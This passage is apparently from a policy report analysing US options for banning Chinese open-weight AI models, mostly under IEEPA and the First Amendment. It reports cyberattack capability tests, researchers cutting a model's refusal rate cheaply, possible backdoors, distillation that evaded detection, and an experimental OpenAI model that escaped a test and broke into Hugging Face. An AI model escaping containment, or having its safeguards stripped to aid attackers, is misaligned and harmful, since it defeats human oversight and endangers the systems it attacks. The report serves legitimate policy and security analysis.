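Developers build censorship into a model's weights during training, so it remains after a download. Before offering a model to the public in China, a developer must show the internet regulator that the model meets strict content rules, as Just Security explains. In CAISI's 2025 test, the DeepSeek models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

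How much a model's political slant matters depends on the task. A slant on Taiwan's history could mislead a student, but it would hardly affect a summary of a complaint about a rental apartment. Companies can also retrain open-weight models to remove the slant. Slant is legally the weakest of the threats as a reason for a ban, because it concerns what Americans may read.

Insecure code is more serious because it can end up in the user's own software. The House committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A programmer might not notice the flaws, and running the model offline would not prevent them.

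The researchers found a pattern in the code, which does not prove that anyone intended it. Training a model to avoid certain subjects may also worsen its other work on prompts that mention them. A deliberate backdoor would be a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger the developer chose. CAISI's hijacking tests measure how easily an outsider can take over a model, so a good score does not rule out a backdoor. Companies can reduce the danger of insecure code by reviewing and testing what the model writes, as they should with code from any source.

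### Help with hacking

The chairmen are most worried about cyberattacks, and publishing a model's weights makes that problem worse. A company that hosts a model can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can do either once a hacker has the weights.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked the model to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most dangerous stage, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

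The testers also gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack once, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times.

These results overstate what K3 could do against a real company, since the network had no active defenders and its designers had built in a route for the attack. But they understate the danger K3 poses relative to American models. To measure full ability, the testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, which are on when the public uses those models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary criminal may therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger American model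 that refuses to help.

The gap that the testers measured in July did not last. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model originally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but researchers could cut the refusal rate to 3 to 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

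The committees also cite a real attack on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker breached them over a few days in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker, who could have downloaded the model's weights anywhere. A ban might make the models slightly harder for criminals in the United States to find, but it would mainly affect people who obey the law.

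Some of those people defend networks. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff asked a closed American model to analyze the intrusion data, but the model's safeguards treated the request as a hacking attempt and blocked it. They then analyzed the data with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

The example shows why defenders want a capable model that they control. It is weaker support for Chinese models in particular, because an equally good American open-weight model could have done the same job. None seems to have been available, though, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's compliance helped Hugging Face, but it also helps attackers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused a task that involved building an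 exploit step by step.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

The chairmen compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. They say Chinese AI developers are running at heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing power, and charging prices that American developers struggle to match. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

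The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models would give the Communist Party leverage abroad and Chinese intelligence more systems to attack, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for lower initial costs.

In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) also expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. This would hurt American companies that had planned to use the next version. But unlike a cloud service, a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms.

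The best evidence on how hard it is to stop using Chinese models comes from DoorDash, which told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A ban would also cause the disruption that the chairmen fear from Beijing, and cause it sooner. Their case for early action depends on a prediction that companies will build the models into more of their systems every year. That prediction is reasonable, but it supports better American alternatives at least as much as it supports a ban.

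### Distillation

When a Chinese developer distills an American model, it harms the American developer but may not harm the people who later use the Chinese model. Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to an article in Just Security. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. The White House made its own accusation of "industrial-scale" campaigns on April 23, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

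The government gave its most detailed evidence on September 8, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. They called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*).

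According to the agencies, the companies opened fraudulent accounts in bulk, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the traffic came from. If an American company blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another. Some operators asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

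The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They listed several American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and for R1, its reasoning model. Some of these, including GPT-5, came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later updates, not for the breakthrough that shook markets in January 2025.

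The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" and presented no direct evidence that the state had ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Legitimate customers who use a model heavily could also get worse answers as a result.

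The most disputed charge is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made the accusation in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from any other model. AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that, given the timeline, "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

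The dates support Lambert's argument. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days when the June export order forced Anthropic to switch it off, and Moonshot launched K3 about two weeks after the order ended. That is far too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch.

Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, which takes much less data. The agencies allege that one of the six companies redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Paganini says that company was Moonshot, but SecureWorld says it was MiniMax. The timing argument also does not apply to the other 17 American models that Moonshot allegedly used for K3 and its predecessor K2, a total reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

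Even if the distillation charge is true, it may not justify a ban. Distillation is common in legitimate work, and Kratsios himself said it plays a vital role in open development. Atlantic Council fellow JP Schnapper-Casteras argues that the government should prosecute account fraud and any theft of trade secrets, because the wrong is in how a company obtained the answers.

Just Security suggests that companies complain to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude imports that infringe intellectual property. That route looks limited, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods but not data sent electronically.

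### Testing every model instead of banning some

American companies that use or profit from open models quickly opposed a ban. On July 22 the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that losing models available abroad would act as a "tax on intelligence", raising American startups' costs while foreign competitors kept full access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes founders who use American models, so it overstates how many a ban on Chinese models would hurt.

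In a second letter, published on July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others argued that openness strengthens competition and may be one of the most important paths to safety. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells the chips that run downloaded models. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the initial signatories. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the industry's appeal.

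Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants measures to stop distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". Just Security sees these measures as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open-source competitors based on unproven allegations. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest, but it is also one of the companies whose models the six Chinese firms allegedly copied. Distillation can also be restricted without banning models.

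Anthropic also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and Just Security would base the whole policy on such tests. Before selling a model in the United States, every developer, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body for such testing, modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. China already screens foreign models before release, so it would have little basis for objecting in principle.

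Applying the same tests to American and foreign models would counter the charge of protectionism and identify dangerous American models too, but it would not address distillation or dependence. Because anyone who runs a model's weights can remove its safeguards, the tests would also need to measure what the model can do without them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

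A test can also come too late. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service first, so the British and American testers could publish their results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. But Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, and CAISI's assessment is dated July 8. If the model had failed, regulators could have barred American companies from selling it, but people would already have had three weeks to download it.

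## Could an emergency order ban a foreign AI model?

Suppose a president uses IEEPA against DeepSeek instead of waiting for a testing system, and the Commerce Department reissues its five TikTok prohibitions from 2020 with DeepSeek's name in them. No president has issued such an order, and no court has decided whether IEEPA's exceptions protect an AI model. Any prediction of how a court would rule therefore depends on comparisons with older cases, above all the two TikTok rulings.

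### Rewriting the TikTok list

The 2020 list covered services that helped "the TikTok mobile application" to function. If the drafters only replaced TikTok's name with DeepSeek's, the list would miss the company's website, API and weights. Each prohibition would need broader words, such as "DeepSeek's applications, models and services".

Even then, the prohibitions on hosting, content delivery and internet transit would achieve little, because they bind American suppliers and DeepSeek's own service sends users' questions to China. The TikTok transit prohibition, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, applied only to services "directly contracted or arranged" for the app. With the same wording, an ordinary internet provider could keep carrying traffic to DeepSeek's website, and Americans could open it in a browser.

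The app store prohibition would have more effect, because most people get phone apps from app stores. So would the prohibition on using the product's "constituent code, functions, or services" in software that people in the United States can access, because it would cover American products that rely on DeepSeek's API or weights.

The exemption for users would also need rewriting. In 2020 the department exempted information that TikTok users exchanged with one another. DeepSeek's users exchange information with the company, so the old exemption would protect almost nobody. An exemption that covered users' questions and DeepSeek's answers would exempt the whole service.

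The president would also have to choose an emergency on which to base the order. The video makers who sued over the TikTok ban argued that it did not respond to the emergency declared in 2019 and needed a new one, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did not rule on that argument. A president could avoid this objection by declaring a separate emergency over foreign AI.

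### The developer's app

DeepSeek owns the app and runs the service behind it, so the government could easily show the foreign interest in property that IEEPA requires. It would first run into difficulty with the statute's exceptions.

The personal-communication exception helped TikTok but would probably not help DeepSeek. Judge Nichols held that a communication falls outside the exception only if something of value passes between the people communicating, and he treated TikTok as a carrier of other people's messages. DeepSeek is itself a party to the conversation and receives the user's data. It is also doubtful that an exchange with a machine is "personal" communication.

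A challenger would do better with the informational-materials exception, since DeepSeek's users send text to China and receive text back. When Congress widened the exception in 1994, members wrote that they wanted information to flow "without regard to the type of information". According to Harvard Law Review, the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 are arguably informational materials, and the same reasoning would apply to DeepSeek's.

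The government's best reply comes from a Justice Department rule, also issued under IEEPA, that restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. The rule's definition, in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, covers only "expressive material" and excludes anything that does not fully exist at the time of the transaction, such as a dataset that a seller assembles to a buyer's specifications. A model's answer to one user's question looks similar.

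But Congress did not limit the exception to expressive material, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Commerce would also be relying on a definition that another department wrote for a different program. Judge Beetlestone noted that weakness when the government relied on a Treasury rule in the TikTok case.

If the answers count as information, Beetlestone's test, which looks at a ban's effect, favors the challenger. The comparison with TikTok is not exact, though, because Americans could still reach DeepSeek through a browser. Under her test, a ban that left this access open would be easier to defend than one that blocked it.

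Nichols's test looks at the government's aim, so the result depends on what officials write. An order justified by complaints about slanted answers would target information and would probably fail. An order justified by data collection would be safer, but less safe than it first appears, because the most sensitive data a chatbot collects is the text people type into it. If officials argue that Americans are telling China their secrets, they are describing an export of information.

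Nichols accepted that the government may act against online espionage. Officials would therefore do better to focus the memorandum on device details, typing patterns and the code that security researchers linked to China Mobile, and to leave out the content of conversations.

The *Amirnazmi* decision, which lets the government restrict custom-made software but not mass-produced material, also helps the government, since the model generates each answer for one person. But the court's reasoning applies less well to DeepSeek. The court was weighing the free exchange of information against "material support for hostile regimes", and Amirnazmi was supplying Iran with planning software. DeepSeek's answers go to Americans, who pay nothing for the app. China does benefit from the data it gains, but that benefit is different from a working industrial tool.

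### The speech of chatbot users

In January 2025, two weeks after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, law professor Josh Blackman argued that a DeepSeek ban would raise fewer First Amendment problems than that law did. In *If Biden Knocked Tiktok, Can Trump Deep-Six DeepSeek?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he accepted that TikTok creators arguably had a right to use the app to make videos, but wrote of DeepSeek that "there is not a similar expressive interest here". He thought some algorithmic output might deserve protection, but that the claim becomes harder to justify as the human mind contributes less.

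He also suspected that typing privileged material into DeepSeek could cost a client the protection of attorney-client confidentiality.

Blackman's argument is persuasive about DeepSeek's own speech rights. The company has no First Amendment rights in China, and courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the output of Character.AI's companion chatbots as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

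That right is the main reply to Blackman. Corliss Lamont had written nothing in the *Peking Review*, but the Supreme Court protected his right to receive it without first asking the government. Someone who reads DeepSeek's account of a historical event is in a similar position, if the account counts as speech. Users also write with chatbots, and a letter or speech drafted with DeepSeek's help becomes the user's own expression when the user sends or delivers it.

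Still, DeepSeek users would lose less than TikTok's creators, because they can install another chatbot the same day, while a creator would lose an audience that took years to build. Courts consider such alternatives when they apply intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court used in *TikTok v. Garland*. An order based on data collection would probably face that test and might well pass it, but one based on slanted answers would face strict scrutiny, and *Lamont* would be a serious obstacle.

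An injunction would also be harder to get because users could switch to other chatbots. Beetlestone at first concluded that even three TikTok creators with millions of followers had not shown irreparable harm, and DeepSeek users would have a weaker claim. If the order let American companies run DeepSeek's weights, users could keep using the same model without sending data to China.

### The hosted model

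An American startup that pays for DeepSeek's API has a contract with a Chinese company and sends it money and data. IEEPA was written for this kind of dealing. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Treasury sanctions on Russia already restrict certain "cloud-based services", although those sanctions cover services supplied to Russia rather than from an adversary.

The informational-materials exception is harder to apply to an AI model's API than to the TikTok app, because much of what an API returns goes to other programs. A model might label incoming emails, write code or send instructions to software without anyone reading the result. The Justice Department's definition excludes "technical, functional" data, and these outputs fit that description better than an essay does. But the same API also returns translations and articles. A judge would have to classify the service as a whole or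 separate its uses, which neither TikTok judge had to do.

*Amirnazmi* helps the government more with the API than with the app. A startup that buys API credits pays for text before it is generated, which the Treasury rule in that case forbids. If the startup sued in Pennsylvania, the judge would have to follow *Amirnazmi*. It would have a better chance in Washington, D.C., where Judge Nichols thought the Treasury had read its powers too broadly.

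Commerce could also write a cleaner memorandum about the API that describes what each request sends to China and cites CAISI's finding that attackers hijacked agents running on DeepSeek models far more often than agents running on American ones. Preventing theft and sabotage is an acceptable aim under Nichols's test. The government could argue that the effect on information is slight under Beetlestone's test, because the startup could send the same requests to an American company running the same model.

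The startup and its customers would hold the speech claim. They could argue that the government had taken away a tool they use to write and publish. The government would reply that it had restricted one foreign supplier, and that publishers have no constitutional right to a particular source of ink. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and the government's data argument is strongest when every request leaves the country.

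A startup could show irreparable harm more easily than an ordinary user. It would have to test and adjust its product for another model, and it could not recover those costs. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model could take up to six months, although moving to an American host of the same weights should be quicker.

### Weights that an American company runs

The government's legal position is much weaker when an American company downloads the weights from an American site and runs them on its own machines. The company owns both the machines and its copy of the weights, so any foreign interest has to come from the developer's copyright or license. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the files as long as they keep the copyright notice.

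The government could argue, as it did against Kaspersky, that a foreign developer's intellectual property rights are enough of a property interest for an order to apply. But it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, because US copyright law requires a human author and a computer sets the weights during training.

If a foreign copyright makes a downloaded file subject to IEEPA, it does the same for every foreign novel on an American bookshelf. That is a possible reading of the act, and it would explain why Congress needed an exception for publications. The government's case would then depend heavily on showing that model weights fall outside that exception.

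The challenger would cite the Tornado Cash ruling, in which a federal appeals court held that programs nobody could own or control were not property. According to the law firm BCLP's note *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, the developers had irrevocably given up control, and the reasoning would not seem to apply to operators who keep some control. Similarly, DeepSeek cannot change, recall or switch off a downloaded copy of its model. But the judges also contrasted the programs with copyrights, which people do own, so the comparison helps the challenger most if model weights have no copyright. A challenger would prefer to sue in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, where the ruling binds trial judges.

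The result could vary by license. If a license requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, the developer's right to demand payment is a much clearer foreign interest than a copyright notice. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them. That gives a developer a commercial reason to want its models widely used, but hoping for future sales does not give it a property right in copies that others already hold.

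### Are weights information?

The government's best argument that model weights are not "informational materials" is the Justice Department's exclusion of technical and functional data from that category. People run weights rather than read them, and the government would compare the file to a machine part sent over the internet. It would add that nobody learns anything from looking at billions of numbers.

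The challenger's best evidence that software can be informational material comes from Treasury sanctions rules. One, reproduced by FindLaw, excludes certain export-controlled items from the informational-materials exception, "including software" that is "not publicly available". The Treasury's Cuba rule, on CustomsMobile, has a similar exclusion. If software could never be informational material, the Treasury would have had no reason to exclude only non-public software. This inference is reasonable but limited, because both exclusions concern export controls and neither explicitly protects public software.

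Congress also listed CD-ROMs in the statute, and people already used them for software in 1994. The *Amirnazmi* court denied protection only to a program adapted to one buyer, not to software in general. If published weights are information, they are protected under that distinction because every copy is the same.

A company that hires DeepSeek to retrain a model on the company's data is buying a custom product, which the government can restrict. The Justice Department's definition also excludes the "alteration or enhancement" of existing material. An American company could therefore have a right to import the standard file but not to buy a version tailored to its business.

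The government could also argue that the exception protects only importing and exporting, and that nothing crosses a border when an American company runs a model file already in the country for American customers. TikTok's case did not raise this argument. An order could in theory allow downloading the model and forbid only running it.

The challenger would reply that Congress wrote "indirectly" to prevent this kind of workaround. Permission to import a model that nobody may run would be even less useful than permission to buy Cuban posters through blocked accounts. This reply seems stronger, at least if the order also covers copies people haven't yet downloaded.

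For model weights, whether they count as information matters more than which of the two TikTok tests a court applies. In Nichols's newspaper example, the government could stop the drug smuggling because the drugs were separate from the news. With a model, any hidden backdoor would be in the same file that the challenger calls information. The government could compare its order to a recall of books printed with poisonous ink, which would not be a rule about books. But a publisher could reprint the same text in safe ink, while nobody yet has a reliable way to remove an unknown backdoor from a model and certify that the rest is clean.

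Usage data helps the challenger on the effect test. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. The figure overstates Americans' reliance on these models, because OpenRouter has customers worldwide and serves developers rather than the general public. Even so, a judge would be unlikely to call the effect of a ban tangential.

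### The speech of American hosts and developers

A ban on weights would mostly affect speech by Americans. Sites such as Hugging Face publish the files, much as a library makes books available. Developers adapt them and publish the results, often with a paper explaining the method. Companies that host a model choose its instructions and decide what it may discuss, and their customers read and use the answers.

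Researchers who publish adapted models have the best First Amendment claim. *Junger* held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and researchers study and compare weights for similar reasons. If researchers needed a license before publishing, they could challenge the requirement as a prior restraint. The government would answer that weights are closer to compiled programs, which the code cases did not rule on. Under *Junger*, it could also regulate what the file does when someone runs it, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

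The government might cite *Arcara*, the case about closing a bookstore because of prostitution, to avoid scrutiny altogether. It tried this in the TikTok case, but Beetlestone replied that *Arcara* concerned a law that applied to everyone, while the TikTok prohibitions covered only specified dealings with one app. An order that named DeepSeek would have the same weakness. A safety standard for all models, like the testing program that Just Security recommends, would be much closer to *Arcara*.

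A ban on a foreign AI model would have a harder time passing intermediate scrutiny than the TikTok law did in *Garland*, where the Supreme Court relied on the flow of users' data to China. That concern largely disappears when an American company runs the model. The government would have to argue instead that the model helps hackers, writes insecure code or contains hidden triggers. But banning lawful American hosts would do little to stop hackers from using the model, and there is little public evidence that any insecure code or hidden triggers are intentional.

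An order against both the app and the weights could also be harder to defend in court than one against the app alone. If American-hosted copies stay lawful, the government can argue that the app's users have an adequate substitute, but it loses that argument if it bans the copies too. Commerce would also need to explain why running the weights in the United States was not a reasonable alternative to a complete ban, since Nichols ruled against Ross for ignoring an equally obvious alternative. The House committees' view that American hosting substantially reduces the risk would make that harder to explain.

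### Renamed and adapted models

The Atlantic Council article against a general ban raises the question of how such a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a later version hosted in Europe. The prohibition on using DeepSeek's code in other software would seem to cover both, provided people in the United States could access them. It is much less clear how officials would prove the connection to DeepSeek.

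A renamed copy is easy to identify because its files are identical to the original's, and a computer can compare them in seconds. A fine-tuned model, which a developer has trained further on new data, keeps the original's structure, and its numbers usually stay close to the original's. Compression rounds the numbers to make the file smaller. Officials could still trace many of these models if they had the files, but a company that sells only access to a model does not have to show them to anyone.

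Cursor's use of a Moonshot model came to light because an outside developer noticed it in a popular product. Cursor's maker acknowledged the use, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. A Chinese model that sorts invoices inside an insurance company would not attract the same attention.

Distillation weakens the connection further. If an American developer trains a new model on DeepSeek's answers, that model need not contain any of DeepSeek's weights, and the government could hardly claim that DeepSeek has a property interest in it. An order that covered such models anyway would regulate American software because of where some of its training data came from.

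The legal basis for a ban weakens as the technical one does. If DeepSeek has a copyright in its weights, it may keep an interest in an adapted version that includes them. But the American or European who adapted the model also has interests, including in their own speech. Tom's Hardware points out that companies blend Chinese models with their own data until it is hard to say where the foreign model ends. A judge would want to know where the Commerce Department had drawn that line, and the department could lose under the APA if it had no clear answer.

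An unclear line is more serious because IEEPA's civil penalties do not require a willful violation. A business could be fined for buying a product without knowing that it contained an adapted DeepSeek model. The car rule's approach seems fairer because it restricts only knowing sales by carmakers and exempts older code that no Chinese company still maintains. A similar exemption for AI would cover most downloaded models, which would make the order easier to defend but much less useful.

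### Foreign mirrors

Copies are also hosted on sites outside the United States, and people share them directly through file-sharing networks. An American order does not bind a foreign site that does no business in the United States. Officials could threaten to sanction the site, but someone else could easily post the same file.

The 2020 list would not stop Americans from reaching these copies, because it did not require internet providers to block anything. A new prohibition could require blocking, but blocking a site might also cut off thousands of unrelated models, which would add to the burden on speech. American companies could also run a banned model through a foreign subsidiary. That is riskier, according to Tom's Hardware, because cloud companies check who their customers are and US export controls extend abroad.

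An order would therefore work mainly against large American companies that have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. The most likely chokepoints, of the kind Khawam envisions for export controls, are publishing sites, cloud companies and model-routing services. Individuals and small firms could still get the weights with modest effort. That limits the security benefit, which matters because courts applying intermediate scrutiny ask whether a rule advances its aim.

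### Could an order punish someone for running a file?

The text of IEEPA allows an emergency order to ban a foreign AI model, since a president may prohibit "holding" and "use". Neither the TikTok list nor the Kaspersky ban went that far, so no judge has had to decide whether the government could punish a person for running lawfully acquired software at home.

A free download has no price, so the fixed maximum penalty of $377,700 would apply. In theory, a hobbyist could owe as much as a company with a six-figure contract.

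Every legal weakness of a ban on weights would apply here, along with some new ones. The person may have obtained the file before the order existed and never dealt with DeepSeek. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home, and a court that treated weights as expression would find it hard to allow a harsher rule for them. A company that had spent money adapting the model could claim that the government had taken its property without compensation. TikTok made that claim in 2020, but Judge Nichols did not decide it.

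The major questions doctrine would also be most useful to a challenger here. But in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) considers the doctrine's future far from settled after the Supreme Court's divided tariff decision.

Enforcement would be close to impossible without searching computers. Prosecutors could still add a charge for running a banned model to a case about something else, such as hacking. This would be easier in practice but would face the same legal obstacles.

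### From most to least defensible

The table ranks seven versions of the order from easiest to hardest for the government to defend. No court has ruled on any of them for an AI model, so the ranking is this report's analysis. The last column gives the closest ruling on a subject other than AI models.

| Rank | What the order would forbid | Main obstacle | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paying DeepSeek to adapt or support a model for one customer | Some of the work may be ordinary technical advice | *Amirnazmi* and *Walsh*, for the government |
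| 2 | Buying access to DeepSeek's API, on security grounds | Some of the output is ordinary text | *Amirnazmi*, for the government |
| 3 | Offering DeepSeek's app, while American-hosted copies stay lawful | Questions and answers may be protected information | *Marland* and *TikTok v. Trump*, against the government; *Garland*, for it, but on an act of Congress |
| 4 | Running the weights for American customers | Weak foreign interest, and little data reaches China | The Tornado Cash ruling, against the government |
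| 5 | Publishing the weights on an American site | Everyone gets the same file, and the publisher is American | *Junger*, which protects source code but allows some regulation |
| 6 | Publishing or selling models that others have adapted from DeepSeek's | Americans' own work and speech, and uncertain origins | None close |
| 7 | Running a file that a person already has | All of the above, plus privacy at home | *Stanley*, against the government, on films |

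Either the ban on American hosting or the ban on publishing weights could prove easier to uphold. Courts let the government regulate commercial services such as hosting more freely than publishing, but an American host's answers are domestic and DeepSeek has no obvious interest in them. A judge convinced that weights are functional software might find a publishing ban easier to uphold, because it at least concerns the file that came from China.

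The government's reasons could also change the ranking. If officials justified the API and app bans by objecting to Communist Party narratives, both would probably fail Nichols's test and face strict scrutiny. Sanctions for distillation would be legally safer because they would punish how a company obtained its technology. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill in April 2026 that would direct officials to consider such sanctions under IEEPA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Extending the sanctions to copies of the weights that Americans already run would raise the same questions about property and information.

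## What Washington has done so far about Chinese AI models

The Trump administration has discussed several ways to restrict Chinese AI models since 2025. By early December 2026, the federal measures in force limited only what government agencies and their contractors could use.

### Four plans in 2025

Axios, citing anonymous sources, reported in July 2026 that the administration had considered four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department weighed adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese AI labs that would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' models. The White House considered the order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. In summer 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules within the administration to use its supply-chain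 powers against Chinese open-source models.

These measures would have had very different effects. Americans could still have downloaded a developer's models after it was added to the Entity List, although Axios described a listing as cutting off American access. The advisory would not have been binding. The hosting order and the draft rules could have stopped American companies from offering the models. If the draft rules relied on Commerce's ICTS powers, as seems likely, they could in principle have covered users too.

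Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four, according to Axios. One influential opponent, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, has since left. Diplomacy also held up DeepSeek's approved listing. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

### Kimi K3 and the retreat

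Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 revived these plans. Axios reported on July 20 that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, but officials distanced themselves from the report. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). If it found theft, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them". A 2022 law provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal American trade secrets, but it is doubtful that the answers a company sells to its customers count as secrets.

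Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles spent several weeks debating stronger action, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes reporting by the New York Times. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The ban might not have covered a cloud company that downloaded Moonshot's weights without doing business with it.

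The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would persuade the White House and lock in their lead, so they lobbied against restrictions through private messages, calls and video meetings. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power.

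After these objections, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

In August, the White House completed a framework under which American developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The text, which the White House does not plan to publish, says it should not be interpreted as restricting open models already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that limits on Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating separately. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported on August 28 that the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models.

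On September 8, the security agencies issued an advisory on how American developers could stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. It did not warn American businesses against using Chinese models, which the agencies had considered doing in 2025. As of mid-October, the government had put no developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

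### The order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies

On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued it months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the original release date as July 24, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to June 26. On either date, the ban already existed but had not been announced when newspapers were reporting the administration's retreat.

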